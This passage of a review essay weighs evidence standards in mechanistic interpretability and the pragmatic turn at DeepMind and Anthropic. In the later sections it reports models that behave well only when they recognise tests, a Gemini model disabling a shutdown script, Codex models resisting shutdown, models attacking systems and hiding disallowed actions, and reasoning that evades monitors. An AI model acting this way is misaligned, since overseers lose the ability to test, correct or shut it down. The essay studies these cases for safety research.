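On safety, Potts sides with the sceptics. His example is the extremely sycophantic version of GPT-4o from 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody had detected it from the model's circuits or activations. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and treat interpretability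 as a serious long-term investment.

### What the public has been told

Amodei's essay reached a far larger audience than any of these experiments. He wrote that recent progress made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

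One of Amodei's main pieces of evidence was that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That number reflects the sparse autoencoder (SAE) more than the model, because the researchers chose to give the largest SAE about 34 million latents. About 65% of these never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of those may represent very rare concepts, but only roughly 12 million latents were known to activate at all. Amodei did say that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would make the 30 million a small fraction, and that researchers had found only a few circuits, by hand.

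Amodei was therefore candid in the essay about coverage, but less so about usefulness. He mentioned Golden Gate Claude without saying that a prompt might do the same, although *AxBench* had been out for three months and DeepMind's negative results for one. Both sets of results concern SAEs, however, while his optimism rested mainly on circuits and on the auditing exercise.

It is too early to judge the ten-year bet. The 2027 goal is nearly due but isn't precise enough to check. A test would need a list of problems that other methods had confirmed, the share of them that interpretability detected, its false-alarm rate, and the same figures for behavioural testing.

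In December 2025, Google DeepMind released what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. The company describes the tools as "a microscope" for seeing what models are "thinking about". The comparison is fair in one respect, since nobody expects a microscope to show a whole organism at once. But nine months before the release, DeepMind's own team had found that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can lose information that a plain linear probe would have used.

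## What a good explanation of a network would have to satisfy

A standard for good explanations ought to reject a printout of every multiplication and addition that a network performs on an input. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this printout the "straightforward explanation". It predicts the output perfectly, beats any random control, and leaves out nothing the network did, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

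### Matching the network's own method

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Suppose a network computes 2 × (3 + 5) as 2 × 3 + 2 × 5. An explanation that does the addition first always gives the same output, but here it predicts an intermediate value of 8, where the network has 6 and 10.

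The definition doesn't say how to map the 8, which is one number, to an activation, which is a long list of numbers. Someone has to choose that map, and Sutter and colleagues proved that if the choice is free enough, any algorithm can match the network. The straightforward explanation also satisfies the definition, since its intermediate steps are the activations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It must be about the model itself, not the product built around it, refer to real parts, give a causal chain without gaps, and make predictions that could fail. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to something real but doesn't give a causal chain. The straightforward explanation meets all four, so the conditions specify what kind of explanation is wanted but don't determine which one is best.

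Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers can recognise when an explanation matches a network's own method. They borrow the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true. Similarly, an explanation probably resembles the network's method if it predicts the network's activations at every layer and those activations behave as representations under intervention.

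Successful predictions support an explanation only to the extent that a wrong explanation would have failed. Wrong explanations sometimes succeed, as Makelov and colleagues showed with a direction in a random MLP block and Sutter and colleagues showed with a match to an untrained model. But the match to the untrained model did badly on new names, so successful predictions are much stronger evidence when they concern cases that weren't used to find the explanation.

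### The conjecture that people can understand networks

If an explanation is meant to match the network's own method, people have to be able to understand that method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises must have compressed regularities in its training data, and therefore contains structure for an explanation to describe. But people may not be able to understand that structure in its compressed form, just as they can't read a zipped document in a text editor.

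They fill the gap with a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of an intelligence in some "explanatory complexity class", a term not yet defined. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". If the conjecture is false, networks may rely on "alien concepts" that nobody can translate into human terms, and researchers would sometimes have to choose between a faithful explanation and an understandable one.

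Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for the conjecture, and ask others to formalise and prove it. It would be hard to refute by experiment, because the strong form allows people as much time and as many aids as they need. *AlgZoo* reports a failed attempt to understand a network with 432 parameters, but a defender of the conjecture can say the researchers needed more time.

Interpretability also needs the conjecture less than Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest when they call even its weak form essential. Someone looking for one dangerous mechanism needs to understand that mechanism, not most of the model. Zeiler and Fergus improved an image classifier after understanding a problem in its early layers. But nobody knows beforehand whether a dangerous mechanism will be among the readable ones.

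### Explanatory virtues

When two explanations both seem valid, philosophers of science compare their virtues, the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. *Evaluating Explanations* gives formulas for about a dozen. The most important ones are below, where E is the explanation and x is the data.

- **Accuracy:** P(x | E), the probability that the explanation gives to the data it was meant to fit.
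- **Fruitfulness:** the same probability for data nobody had when they wrote the explanation.
- **Co-explanation:** log P(x | E) − Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | E), or how much better the explanation predicts the observations together than one at a time.
- **Simplicity:** the number of things the explanation posits, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it.
- **Hardness to vary:** no small edit to E increases log P(x | E) − k(E), where k measures complexity.

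Suppose that, on one account, two tasks depend on the same attention head, but other heads may be able to compensate for its loss. The account implies that if a researcher ablates the head, there is a ½ probability that both tasks fail and a ½ probability that neither does. Each task therefore has a ½ probability of failing, and multiplying these separate probabilities gives ¼. If both tasks do fail, the account gets one bit of co-explanation, because the joint probability of ½ is twice that product and log₂ 2 = 1. An account with an unrelated circuit for each task gets zero, because it treats the failures as independent.

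Requiring an explanation to be hard to vary penalises special exceptions. Suppose an explanation gives even odds on each of ten puzzling answers, and adding an exception lets it predict all ten correctly. The exception gains ten bits, so it is worth adding if stating it takes six bits but not if stating it takes fifteen.

The straightforward explanation is accurate but does badly on the other four virtues. It treats every input separately, compresses nothing, and predicts nothing about new inputs, and its accuracy barely changes if someone slightly alters a weight.

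The choice of simplicity measure can change which explanation counts as simplest. If inputs combine one of three colours with one of three shapes, and all nine combinations are equally common, an SAE could have nine "coloured shape" latents or six separate latents for colour and shape. Counting active latents favours the first, which uses one per input instead of two. Measured in bits, the two are equal, because choosing one of nine takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits and so does choosing one of three twice. If the length of the dictionary also counts, the SAE with six latents is simpler. Ayonrinde and others built SAEs around description length and report that this avoided unwanted feature splitting. *Evaluating Explanations* nevertheless treats the right measure of simplicity as an open question, so two researchers can apply the same virtues and prefer different explanations.

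Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rated four methods. Circuits did well on causal detail but badly on co-explanation and general laws, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee, did best overall. The rating isn't fully independent, since Jaburi contributed one of the proofs in the paper that introduced compact proofs.

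### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply three general scientific tests in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. A claim should be open to refutation, hold up across runs and small changes, and predict what will happen in new conditions. None of the four families of methods they rated passed all three.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
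|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks that must make their predictions through a layer of concepts that experts have labelled. In one study of knee X-rays, predictions improved when experts corrected the concepts.

The ratings are only partly justified. The paper gives no scoring rules and no argument for the probing row. The "no" for SAE reproducibility is the best supported, because SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents. But Hu and colleagues cite work in which the subspaces the latents occupied were reproducible, although the individual latents were not.

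The attention row is too harsh. Attention maps are poor evidence about why a model gave an answer, but a claim such as "this head attends to the previous token" would be easy to refute if it were false, and the same model gives the same attention weights on the same text. The underlying problem is that the table rates methods for falsifiability, which is a property of claims. For example, a probe can support a precise claim about accuracy on new prompts or a vague one about what a layer "encodes". The table also omits circuits and activation patching, so it cannot show that all mechanistic methods fall short.

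The paper's example from machine translation is more useful than its ratings. Spanish requires a gender for "doctor" where English does not, and a model may choose the masculine "el". Suppose all the men in its training data are doctors and all the doctors are men, and a researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose "el". The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which would not. Repeating the experiment on similar data will support both readings, so in this case reproducibility is no substitute for prediction. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses can separate the readings, because each reading predicts that the neuron will respond to different sentences.

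### A logic of inference

Hu and colleagues draw on the history of neuroscience for a set of questions that lead from an observation to a mechanism. Researchers should ask

1. whether neurons, features, circuits or some other unit is the right level for the behaviour;
2. whether the network uses the information they found;
3. what each part does, beyond affecting the output;
4. how the parts depend on one another; and
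5. what stays the same across other models, tasks and training runs.

At every stage, they should also ask how far the answer depends on the way they measured it.

An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth question. Before a mouse makes a movement, neurons on both sides of a motor area show activity that predicts it. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. The two sides are therefore partly redundant and each can restore the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown. Researchers could study a circuit with backup heads in the same way, by ablating the heads separately and together.

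The answer to the fifth question may lead researchers to revisit the first. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a model's algorithm stayed much the same during training while the components that carried it out changed. A claim about particular heads could then stop being true as training continues, even if the claim about the algorithm was right. They therefore want researchers to return to the questions instead of answering each one only once. But their proposal sets no standard for sufficient evidence, so two researchers could follow it and still disagree about when a mechanism is established.

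### Continuous review

Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers keep reviewing claims after publication. Each claim would link to the plots, experiments and assumptions behind it. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the system would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert anyone following them. For example, given the result that backup heads may be counterweights, it would flag every claim that assumes they switch on.

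Some of this reviewing already happens where few people see it. In a forum comment, a researcher retested the indirect object circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from any other input that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, and the researcher wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers.

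Lan and colleagues also suggest grading claims instead of accepting or rejecting them. In their example, software would combine evidence about a circuit into a minimality score between 0 and 1, then convert that score into a letter grade. A separate ten-item checklist covers, among other things, whether a write-up has evidence that the circuit is sufficient, necessary and small, works on new data, and beats null baselines.

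A toy description of an indirect object circuit passed eight items on the checklist, but it lacked results from several random seeds and an analysis of ties. Ties matter when a search repeatedly removes the least important part, because an arbitrary choice between two equally unimportant parts can determine which circuit is left.

This is a useful reminder of what to report, but a weak audit. A language model looks for evidence in the text without repeating any experiment, so a well-written false claim could score ten out of ten. The platform would also need many volunteers, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge it doesn't have yet.

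### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short and the bound high.

Gross and colleagues' main example is a transformer with one attention head and no MLP block. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 such models, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The models use a simple mechanism in which the head attends much more to larger numbers, then copies what it attends to. On average, increasing a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.44.

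Without this explanation, a proof has to run the model on all 64⁴ sequences, nearly 17 million of them. The explanation lets one calculation cover many sequences. Suppose the largest number is at least five greater than the others. Its weight is then at least 3.44⁵, or about 480, times that of each of the other three, so it gets more than 99% of the attention whatever they are. For a 40 in a given position, this covers 36³ = 46,656 sequences at once. (A real proof also has to allow for small departures from the pattern.)

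| Proof | What it relies on | Arithmetic operations | Free parameters left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The model's division into separate paths, and the unimportance of order | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The full mechanism | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the model is right with each of the other numbers separately, it is also right when they occur together. The sub-cubic proof does not check even these combinations one by one.

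The guaranteed accuracy falls because a proof has to allow for the worst case, not the average case, in whatever the explanation leaves out. A more accurate explanation makes that worst case less harmful. The sub-cubic proofs that treat attention as depending only on a number's size gave tighter guarantees for models where this was closer to the truth, even when the proofs were equally long.

Assuming the worst case also makes the method hard to scale. If 10,000 unrelated errors of ±0.01 add up, the total is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 100. A proof has to use 100 unless there is a way to show that the errors don't line up, and there may be no short reason why they don't. Gross and colleagues met this problem even in their small model, which has far fewer matrices to multiply than a language model. Its attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and simplifying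 each one introduced only a small error. But the worst combination of those errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

One suggestion is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which is close to Hilton's proposal to estimate a network's loss from its weights. This would give up certainty for a chance of working on larger models.

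### One claim under every standard

Wang and colleagues claim that 26 named attention heads identify the indirect object in GPT-2 Small, and this claim is among the most thoroughly tested in the field. The table also includes Lin and Liu's disclosure rule and the proposal to treat explanations as statistical estimates.

| Standard | Evidence that would pass | How the claim does |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory faithfulness | Each group of heads carries what the account says, and swapping its activations has the predicted effect | Well for the position signal, but nobody has explained how the heads detect the repeated name |
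| Hardness to vary | Any change to the heads or their roles costs more accuracy than it saves in length | Doubtful, since removing 20% of the edges has little effect |
| Co-explanation | The same roles help explain other tasks | Wang and colleagues studied one task |
| Falsifiability | A stated result that would refute the claim | Well, since repeating both names might have caused no extra errors |
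| Reproducibility | Other templates, searches and ablation methods support the same circuit | Mixed, since scores vary with the ablation method |
| Predictivity | Correct forecasts for new kinds of sentence | One clear success, when errors rose from 0.7% to 23% |
| Logic of inference | Each head's role, how the roles depend on one another, and what recurs in other models | Mixed, since the role of the backup heads is in dispute |
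| Minimal-circuit checklist | All ten kinds of evidence, including several seeds and ties | Lan and colleagues scored only a toy description |
| Disclosure rule | A numbered list of causal assumptions, with reasons | Fails, since the paper has no such section |
| Statistical treatment | Less error than stated alternatives, with the uncertainty reported | Mixed, since it beat random circuits but failed three stricter tests |
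| Compact proof | A guaranteed accuracy on a fixed set of sentences, in far fewer steps than running them all | Out of reach so far, since the max-of-4 model has one head and GPT-2 Small has 144 |

### Where the standards conflict

Simplifying an explanation tends to make it less complete. The version of this circuit without backup and negative heads was more faithful on average but less complete. Someone who values a short explanation will choose this smaller circuit over the larger one, which better shows what happens after an ablation.

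Proofs and statistical estimates treat rare cases differently. Noise that almost never causes an error can prevent a correct explanation from giving a useful proof. If we measure average error instead, a wrong explanation can score well because the inputs on which it fails are rare. Accepting the wrong explanation is the worse mistake if those inputs are jailbreaks.

Grading explanations can also make them harder to falsify. If new evidence lowers a circuit's minimality score from 0.95 to 0.70, its defenders can say the claim has merely become less certain. Setting a threshold before the experiment would prevent this.

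Some of these requirements take much more work to meet than others. Saying in advance what would refute a claim takes a sentence, and listing its causal assumptions takes a page or so. Answering Hu and colleagues' questions may require several new experiments for each part of a circuit. A compact proof needs a formal definition of success, which is easy to write for "output the largest number" and very hard for "refuse harmful requests".

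Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on its intended use. A rough account may be enough to adjust a chatbot's tone, if someone tests the result. Guaranteeing that a model will behave safely on every input requires something like a proof. Even for a model that picks the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues could not produce a short proof that gave a tight bound.

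## The case for the field's current practice

A researcher who had to meet all of these standards before publishing would publish very little, and some leading figures in the field think it is too early to demand them.

### Looking before measuring

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic defend qualitative research, in which someone examines a network's parts and describes what they find. They argue that researchers in a young science don't yet know what to measure, and that if they adopt benchmarks too early, they will compete to refine old ideas and miss new ones. Olah and Jermyn also think qualitative evidence can be strong, because some structures are too surprising to be artefacts of the method.

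The circles that Engels and colleagues found for days and months are good examples. Seven points can be ordered around a circle in 360 ways, ignoring rotations and reflections, so a random arrangement would put the days in the right order about 0.3% of the time and the twelve months about one time in 20 million. The researchers looked at many clusters of latents, but very few concepts have a circular order that a cluster could match by chance.

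Open-ended exploration can also lead to practical work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a project, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal, then noticed that the direction along which activations varied most seemed to represent the Assistant. This gave them their first measurable question, whether holding the model at a high value along this direction would make it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. If they had insisted on a task from the start, they might have found nothing.

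But surprising structures can be illusions. In the late nineteenth century several astronomers drew long, straight canals on Mars, and better telescopes later showed that they had joined up unrelated marks by eye. Even when a structure is real, we can't tell what it does from how surprising it is. The circle of days in GPT-2 isn't there by chance, but the model got most questions about days wrong. The structure may also come from the text and not from training, as with many of the latents that SAEs find in transformers with random weights.

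A field without agreed tests also often relies on reputation to decide which ideas deserve attention. A famous laboratory gets attention for whatever it publishes, while an outsider with an unusual idea has no benchmark score to cite. The history of SAEs fits this pattern. The field adopted them after Anthropic's Golden Gate demonstration, although the demonstration had no baseline. *AxBench* first reported poor results, but Sharkey dates the loss of confidence mainly to DeepMind's negative results two months later, from a team that had spent much of 2024 working on SAEs. A second negative result is naturally more persuasive than a first, but who reported it probably mattered too.

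The same history supports Olah and Jermyn's worry about benchmarks. A benchmark helps only if a good score would change someone's mind about the question they care about. SAE researchers competed on reconstruction error and sparsity, and designed one variant after another to improve them. Google DeepMind's team now says it learned little from this about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, because nobody knew what level of error would be good enough. It learned much more from testing SAEs on tasks.

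Lindsey's compromise is to explore freely and use a task as a final check. Google DeepMind's team recommends a similar but stricter approach, with a time limit, often two weeks. It also wants the check to test behaviour. "This latent is causally meaningful and seems to represent evaluation" is weaker evidence than "adding this vector makes the model blackmail people more often".

### Whether the field already has a paradigm

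Olah and Jermyn's argument depends on the field being young. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a field pre-paradigmatic if its researchers do not yet share a paradigm, meaning a set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Many people describe mechanistic interpretability this way, but Sharkey argues that it inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of how networks of simple units can think.

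| Neuroscience | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Finding the image that most excites a neuron, as Hubel and Wiesel did in 1959 | Reading the passages that most activate a neuron or latent |
| Cooling or burning tissue, or controlling neurons with light | Ablation, patching and steering |
| Sparse coding | SAEs |
| A "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in a human brain | A "Donald Trump" neuron in an image model |

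Sharkey distinguishes two waves within this paradigm. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that networks contained any readable structure, so demonstrating some was a contribution in itself. Polysemantic neurons brought that wave to a crisis, although neuroscientists had known of similar neurons, under the name "mixed selectivity", since perhaps 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with superposition and SAEs, and is now in crisis over problems such as feature splitting and the lack of a definition of "feature".

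However, a shared vocabulary may not be enough. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader quotes Kuhn's remark that paradigms win by being "more successful than their competitors in solving a few problems" that practitioners consider acute. Mechanistic interpretability has three obvious candidates of its own, and each falls short in a different way:

- **The mathematical description of transformers** that Anthropic researchers published in 2021 breaks a model's computation into paths through attention heads. It applies to every transformer, and researchers constantly build on it. But it is too detailed to answer most questions people have about a model, much as a full account of an animal's chemistry would not tell us what the animal wants.
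- **Superposition** has inspired many experiments, but polysemantic neurons have other possible explanations.
- **The linear representation hypothesis** accounts for successful probes after the fact, but rarely predicts which concepts will be linear.

Much of this dispute is about words, since Sharkey and his critics agree that the field's current ideas have serious problems. Sharkey says the answer depends on whether one sees the field as part of neuroscience or of machine learning, and he doubts that it matters much for what researchers should do. A commenter called TsviBT asked what other word people should use for a field with no satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter most.

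If Sharkey is right, interpretability researchers inherited decades of experience with lesions, redundancy and false positives along with the concepts. The field's youth is then a weaker excuse for a missing control, and Olah and Jermyn's plea for patience is less persuasive.

### Whether networks should be easier to study than organisms

Potts offers a different reason for optimism, in reply to sceptics who think that faithful explanations of a system inevitably become more complex as the system does, until they are useless to people. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. An experimenter can record every activation in a network, repeat a run exactly, and change any weight without disturbing the rest, which no biologist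 can do with a brain.

This is a real advantage, but it has not been enough so far. Adam Shai, replying to Sharkey, takes the field's limited progress on such convenient subjects as weak evidence that the ideas inherited from neuroscience are wrong. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard methods from their field on a simulated microprocessor, which is also closed, deterministic and designed by people. They disabled its transistors one at a time while it ran each of three video games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", because transistors carry out simple operations that are not specific to any game.

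Modern AI systems are also less closed than Potts suggests. A model that works as an agent chooses words partly at random, uses outside tools, and reads the results before continuing. The network is still deterministic at each step, but an explanation of one step may be of little use in understanding why the agent did something an hour later.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the aim of mechanistic interpretability is itself mistaken, because complex systems are hard to reduce to small mechanisms.

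1. A mechanistic explanation helps people only if it is short enough for them to grasp.
2. A large AI model is a complex system, whose behaviour comes from a vast number of interacting parts.
3. The behaviour of complex systems generally can't be reduced to a few small mechanisms.
4. Researchers will therefore probably fail to explain large models this way, and should study them at a higher level, much as psychologists study people without tracking individual neurons.

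The first step is mostly right, though an AI system might be able to use an explanation too long for any person to follow. People would then have to trust that system. Few people dispute the second step.

The third step is true of complex systems as wholes, but not of everything they do. In humans, a change to one letter of DNA causes sickle-cell disease, whereas thousands of genetic variants affect height. Biologists could not have known in advance which would have a simple cause. Networks seem to be similarly mixed. Google DeepMind's team found that removing a single direction from a model's activations can stop it from refusing harmful requests. The team thinks networks have some readable structure that drives the most important features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance.

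If that picture is right, Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is strong against a complete explanation of a large model but weak against explanations of particular behaviours. The refusal result is not simply evidence against their view, since a direction spread over thousands of neurons is the kind of higher-level object they want researchers to study. A microprocessor also has many parts, yet an engineer who knows about registers and adders can describe it briefly, so the number of parts alone doesn't make a system hard to explain. Nobody yet knows whether a language model has a comparable set of concepts.

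### Settling for useful results

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up its aim of completely reverse engineering networks. It still considers that aim one reasonable bet among several, but it was disappointed by the progress so far. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and when researchers ablated one part of a model, other parts compensated.

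The team now begins with a practical goal in AI safety, which it calls a North Star. It then chooses a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and should indicate progress towards the goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to more complicated ones only if those fail.

The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Lindsey's team made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this vector, although the field had put far more effort into them.

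The audit is good evidence that work on a model's internals can be useful, because an important test had stopped working and the vector partly repaired it. The 8% is harder to interpret. The vector may have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or it may have contained something related to misbehaviour and caused the bad behaviour itself. Google DeepMind mentions the second possibility but doubts it. Lindsey's team also found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it resort to blackmail, so what a model says about being tested is a poor guide to what a vector has changed.

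Tests that the model can't recognise would help to separate the two explanations. The unsteered model should misbehave in about 8% of comparable tests if the vector only removed suspicion, but the rate should stay near zero if the vector caused the misbehaviour. Such tests are very hard to write, partly because models can recognise text that another model wrote, and this difficulty is why researchers use steering.

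Another of the team's investigations needed no access to activations. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they clarified in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied. This explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade found that some Codex models, which specialise in coding, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

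### Whether tasks crowd out understanding

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that understanding matters most when behaviour can't settle a question about a model. For example, an honest model and one that hides its aims may give the same answers on every test, but researchers could tell them apart if they understood how each works. He also expects real understanding to carry over to future models better than methods that work on current ones.

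Other critics think the pragmatic approach will discourage this kind of work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods require more resources than simple ones but have to compete with them on the same tasks. The work that survives is then the work that performs best on the task, which may not be the work that produces the most understanding. In another comment on the DeepMind post, a reader asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world.

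Newton and Darwin are a biased sample of curiosity-driven researchers, because those whose work led nowhere are mostly forgotten. Google DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but its members disagree about how many. They suspect that too many in the field already do, since this is the work researchers most enjoy, but they find it hard to tell how many people are really attempting complete reverse engineering.

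The team's better reply is that a task can test understanding directly. In one project it supervised, researchers compared a base language model with a version trained to reason through problems. The models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracked to reconsider. The researchers guessed that the base model already knew how to backtrack but not when. They let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when it should backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. It would probably have failed if the base model had been unable to backtrack usefully, so the result supports the guess.

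Auditing exercises like the one Amodei describes could also test Gao's case for understanding. But Google DeepMind's team points out that in one search for a model's hidden goal, the investigators had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to an elaborate text search. A fairer test would withhold the training data and use goals that questioning the model does not reveal. If mechanistic methods found such goals when simpler methods failed, ambitious research would have the measurable benefit that DeepMind's team asks for.

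For now, the ambitious work is far from applying to the models people worry about. In August 2026 Turner and colleagues restated the hope of reading a network as we read a computer program, but the transformer they studied had one layer. Google DeepMind's team expects models that small to have their own quirks and asks for a stronger justification before working on them.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

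Anthropic was the company most closely associated with the ambitious aim of fully explaining how networks work. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved away from that aim. The team now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying what models think at different levels of abstraction.

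Part of the reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, but Lindsey also describes a growing need to find out why models misbehave. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Reading what a model writes is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens one of the simple methods DeepMind's team had recommended a year before.

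Translating activations into text has proved more tractable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

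During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. These results are better evidence of usefulness than there was for SAEs when the field adopted them, and they partly answer the objection about searching through suspicious documents.

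The training does not directly reward true descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and that the describing model may invent thoughts. Suppose the description of an activation is "the user is a nurse, and this is probably a test". The second model might rebuild the activation well using only the first half. An accurate reconstruction would then be no evidence for the second half. A simple check, though not a conclusive one, would be to delete the claim about the test and measure whether the reconstruction gets worse. Lindsey's team already runs monitors based on such tools, but says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

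### Better evidence or smaller claims

Some of the pragmatic work avoids the criticism that its evidence is weak because it claims less. Google DeepMind's team, which used to study models' internals only to understand them, acknowledges that its proposed approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability. The approach includes any work on internals, even if it explains nothing, and any attempt to understand behaviour, with or without examining internals. A company that uses a probe to catch dangerous requests needs to know how often the probe misses one or raises a false alarm. It doesn't need to know whether the probe has found a feature, so disputes over what "feature" means don't affect it.

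Comparing methods on tasks also produces better evidence about which tool works, as it did for SAEs. The pragmatic turn is a good answer to the critics where such claims are concerned.

But safety work soon requires the stronger claims again. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which factors drove its decision. These questions concern the cause of one particular action, so they belong on the top rung of Pearl's ladder. An auditor who reports that a model privately believed it was being tested is also making a third-level claim, about both what an activation represents and how the model used it. A good score on an auditing benchmark makes the tool more credible in general, but it can't establish that the tool's description of a particular activation is right.

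The evidence for such a report has to come from further experiments on the case itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. An auditor could remove the signs that a situation is a test and see whether the description and the model's behaviour both change. If only the description changes, the model may have detected the test without this affecting its behaviour. A company deciding whether to release the model would need to know if detecting the test had changed how the model behaved.
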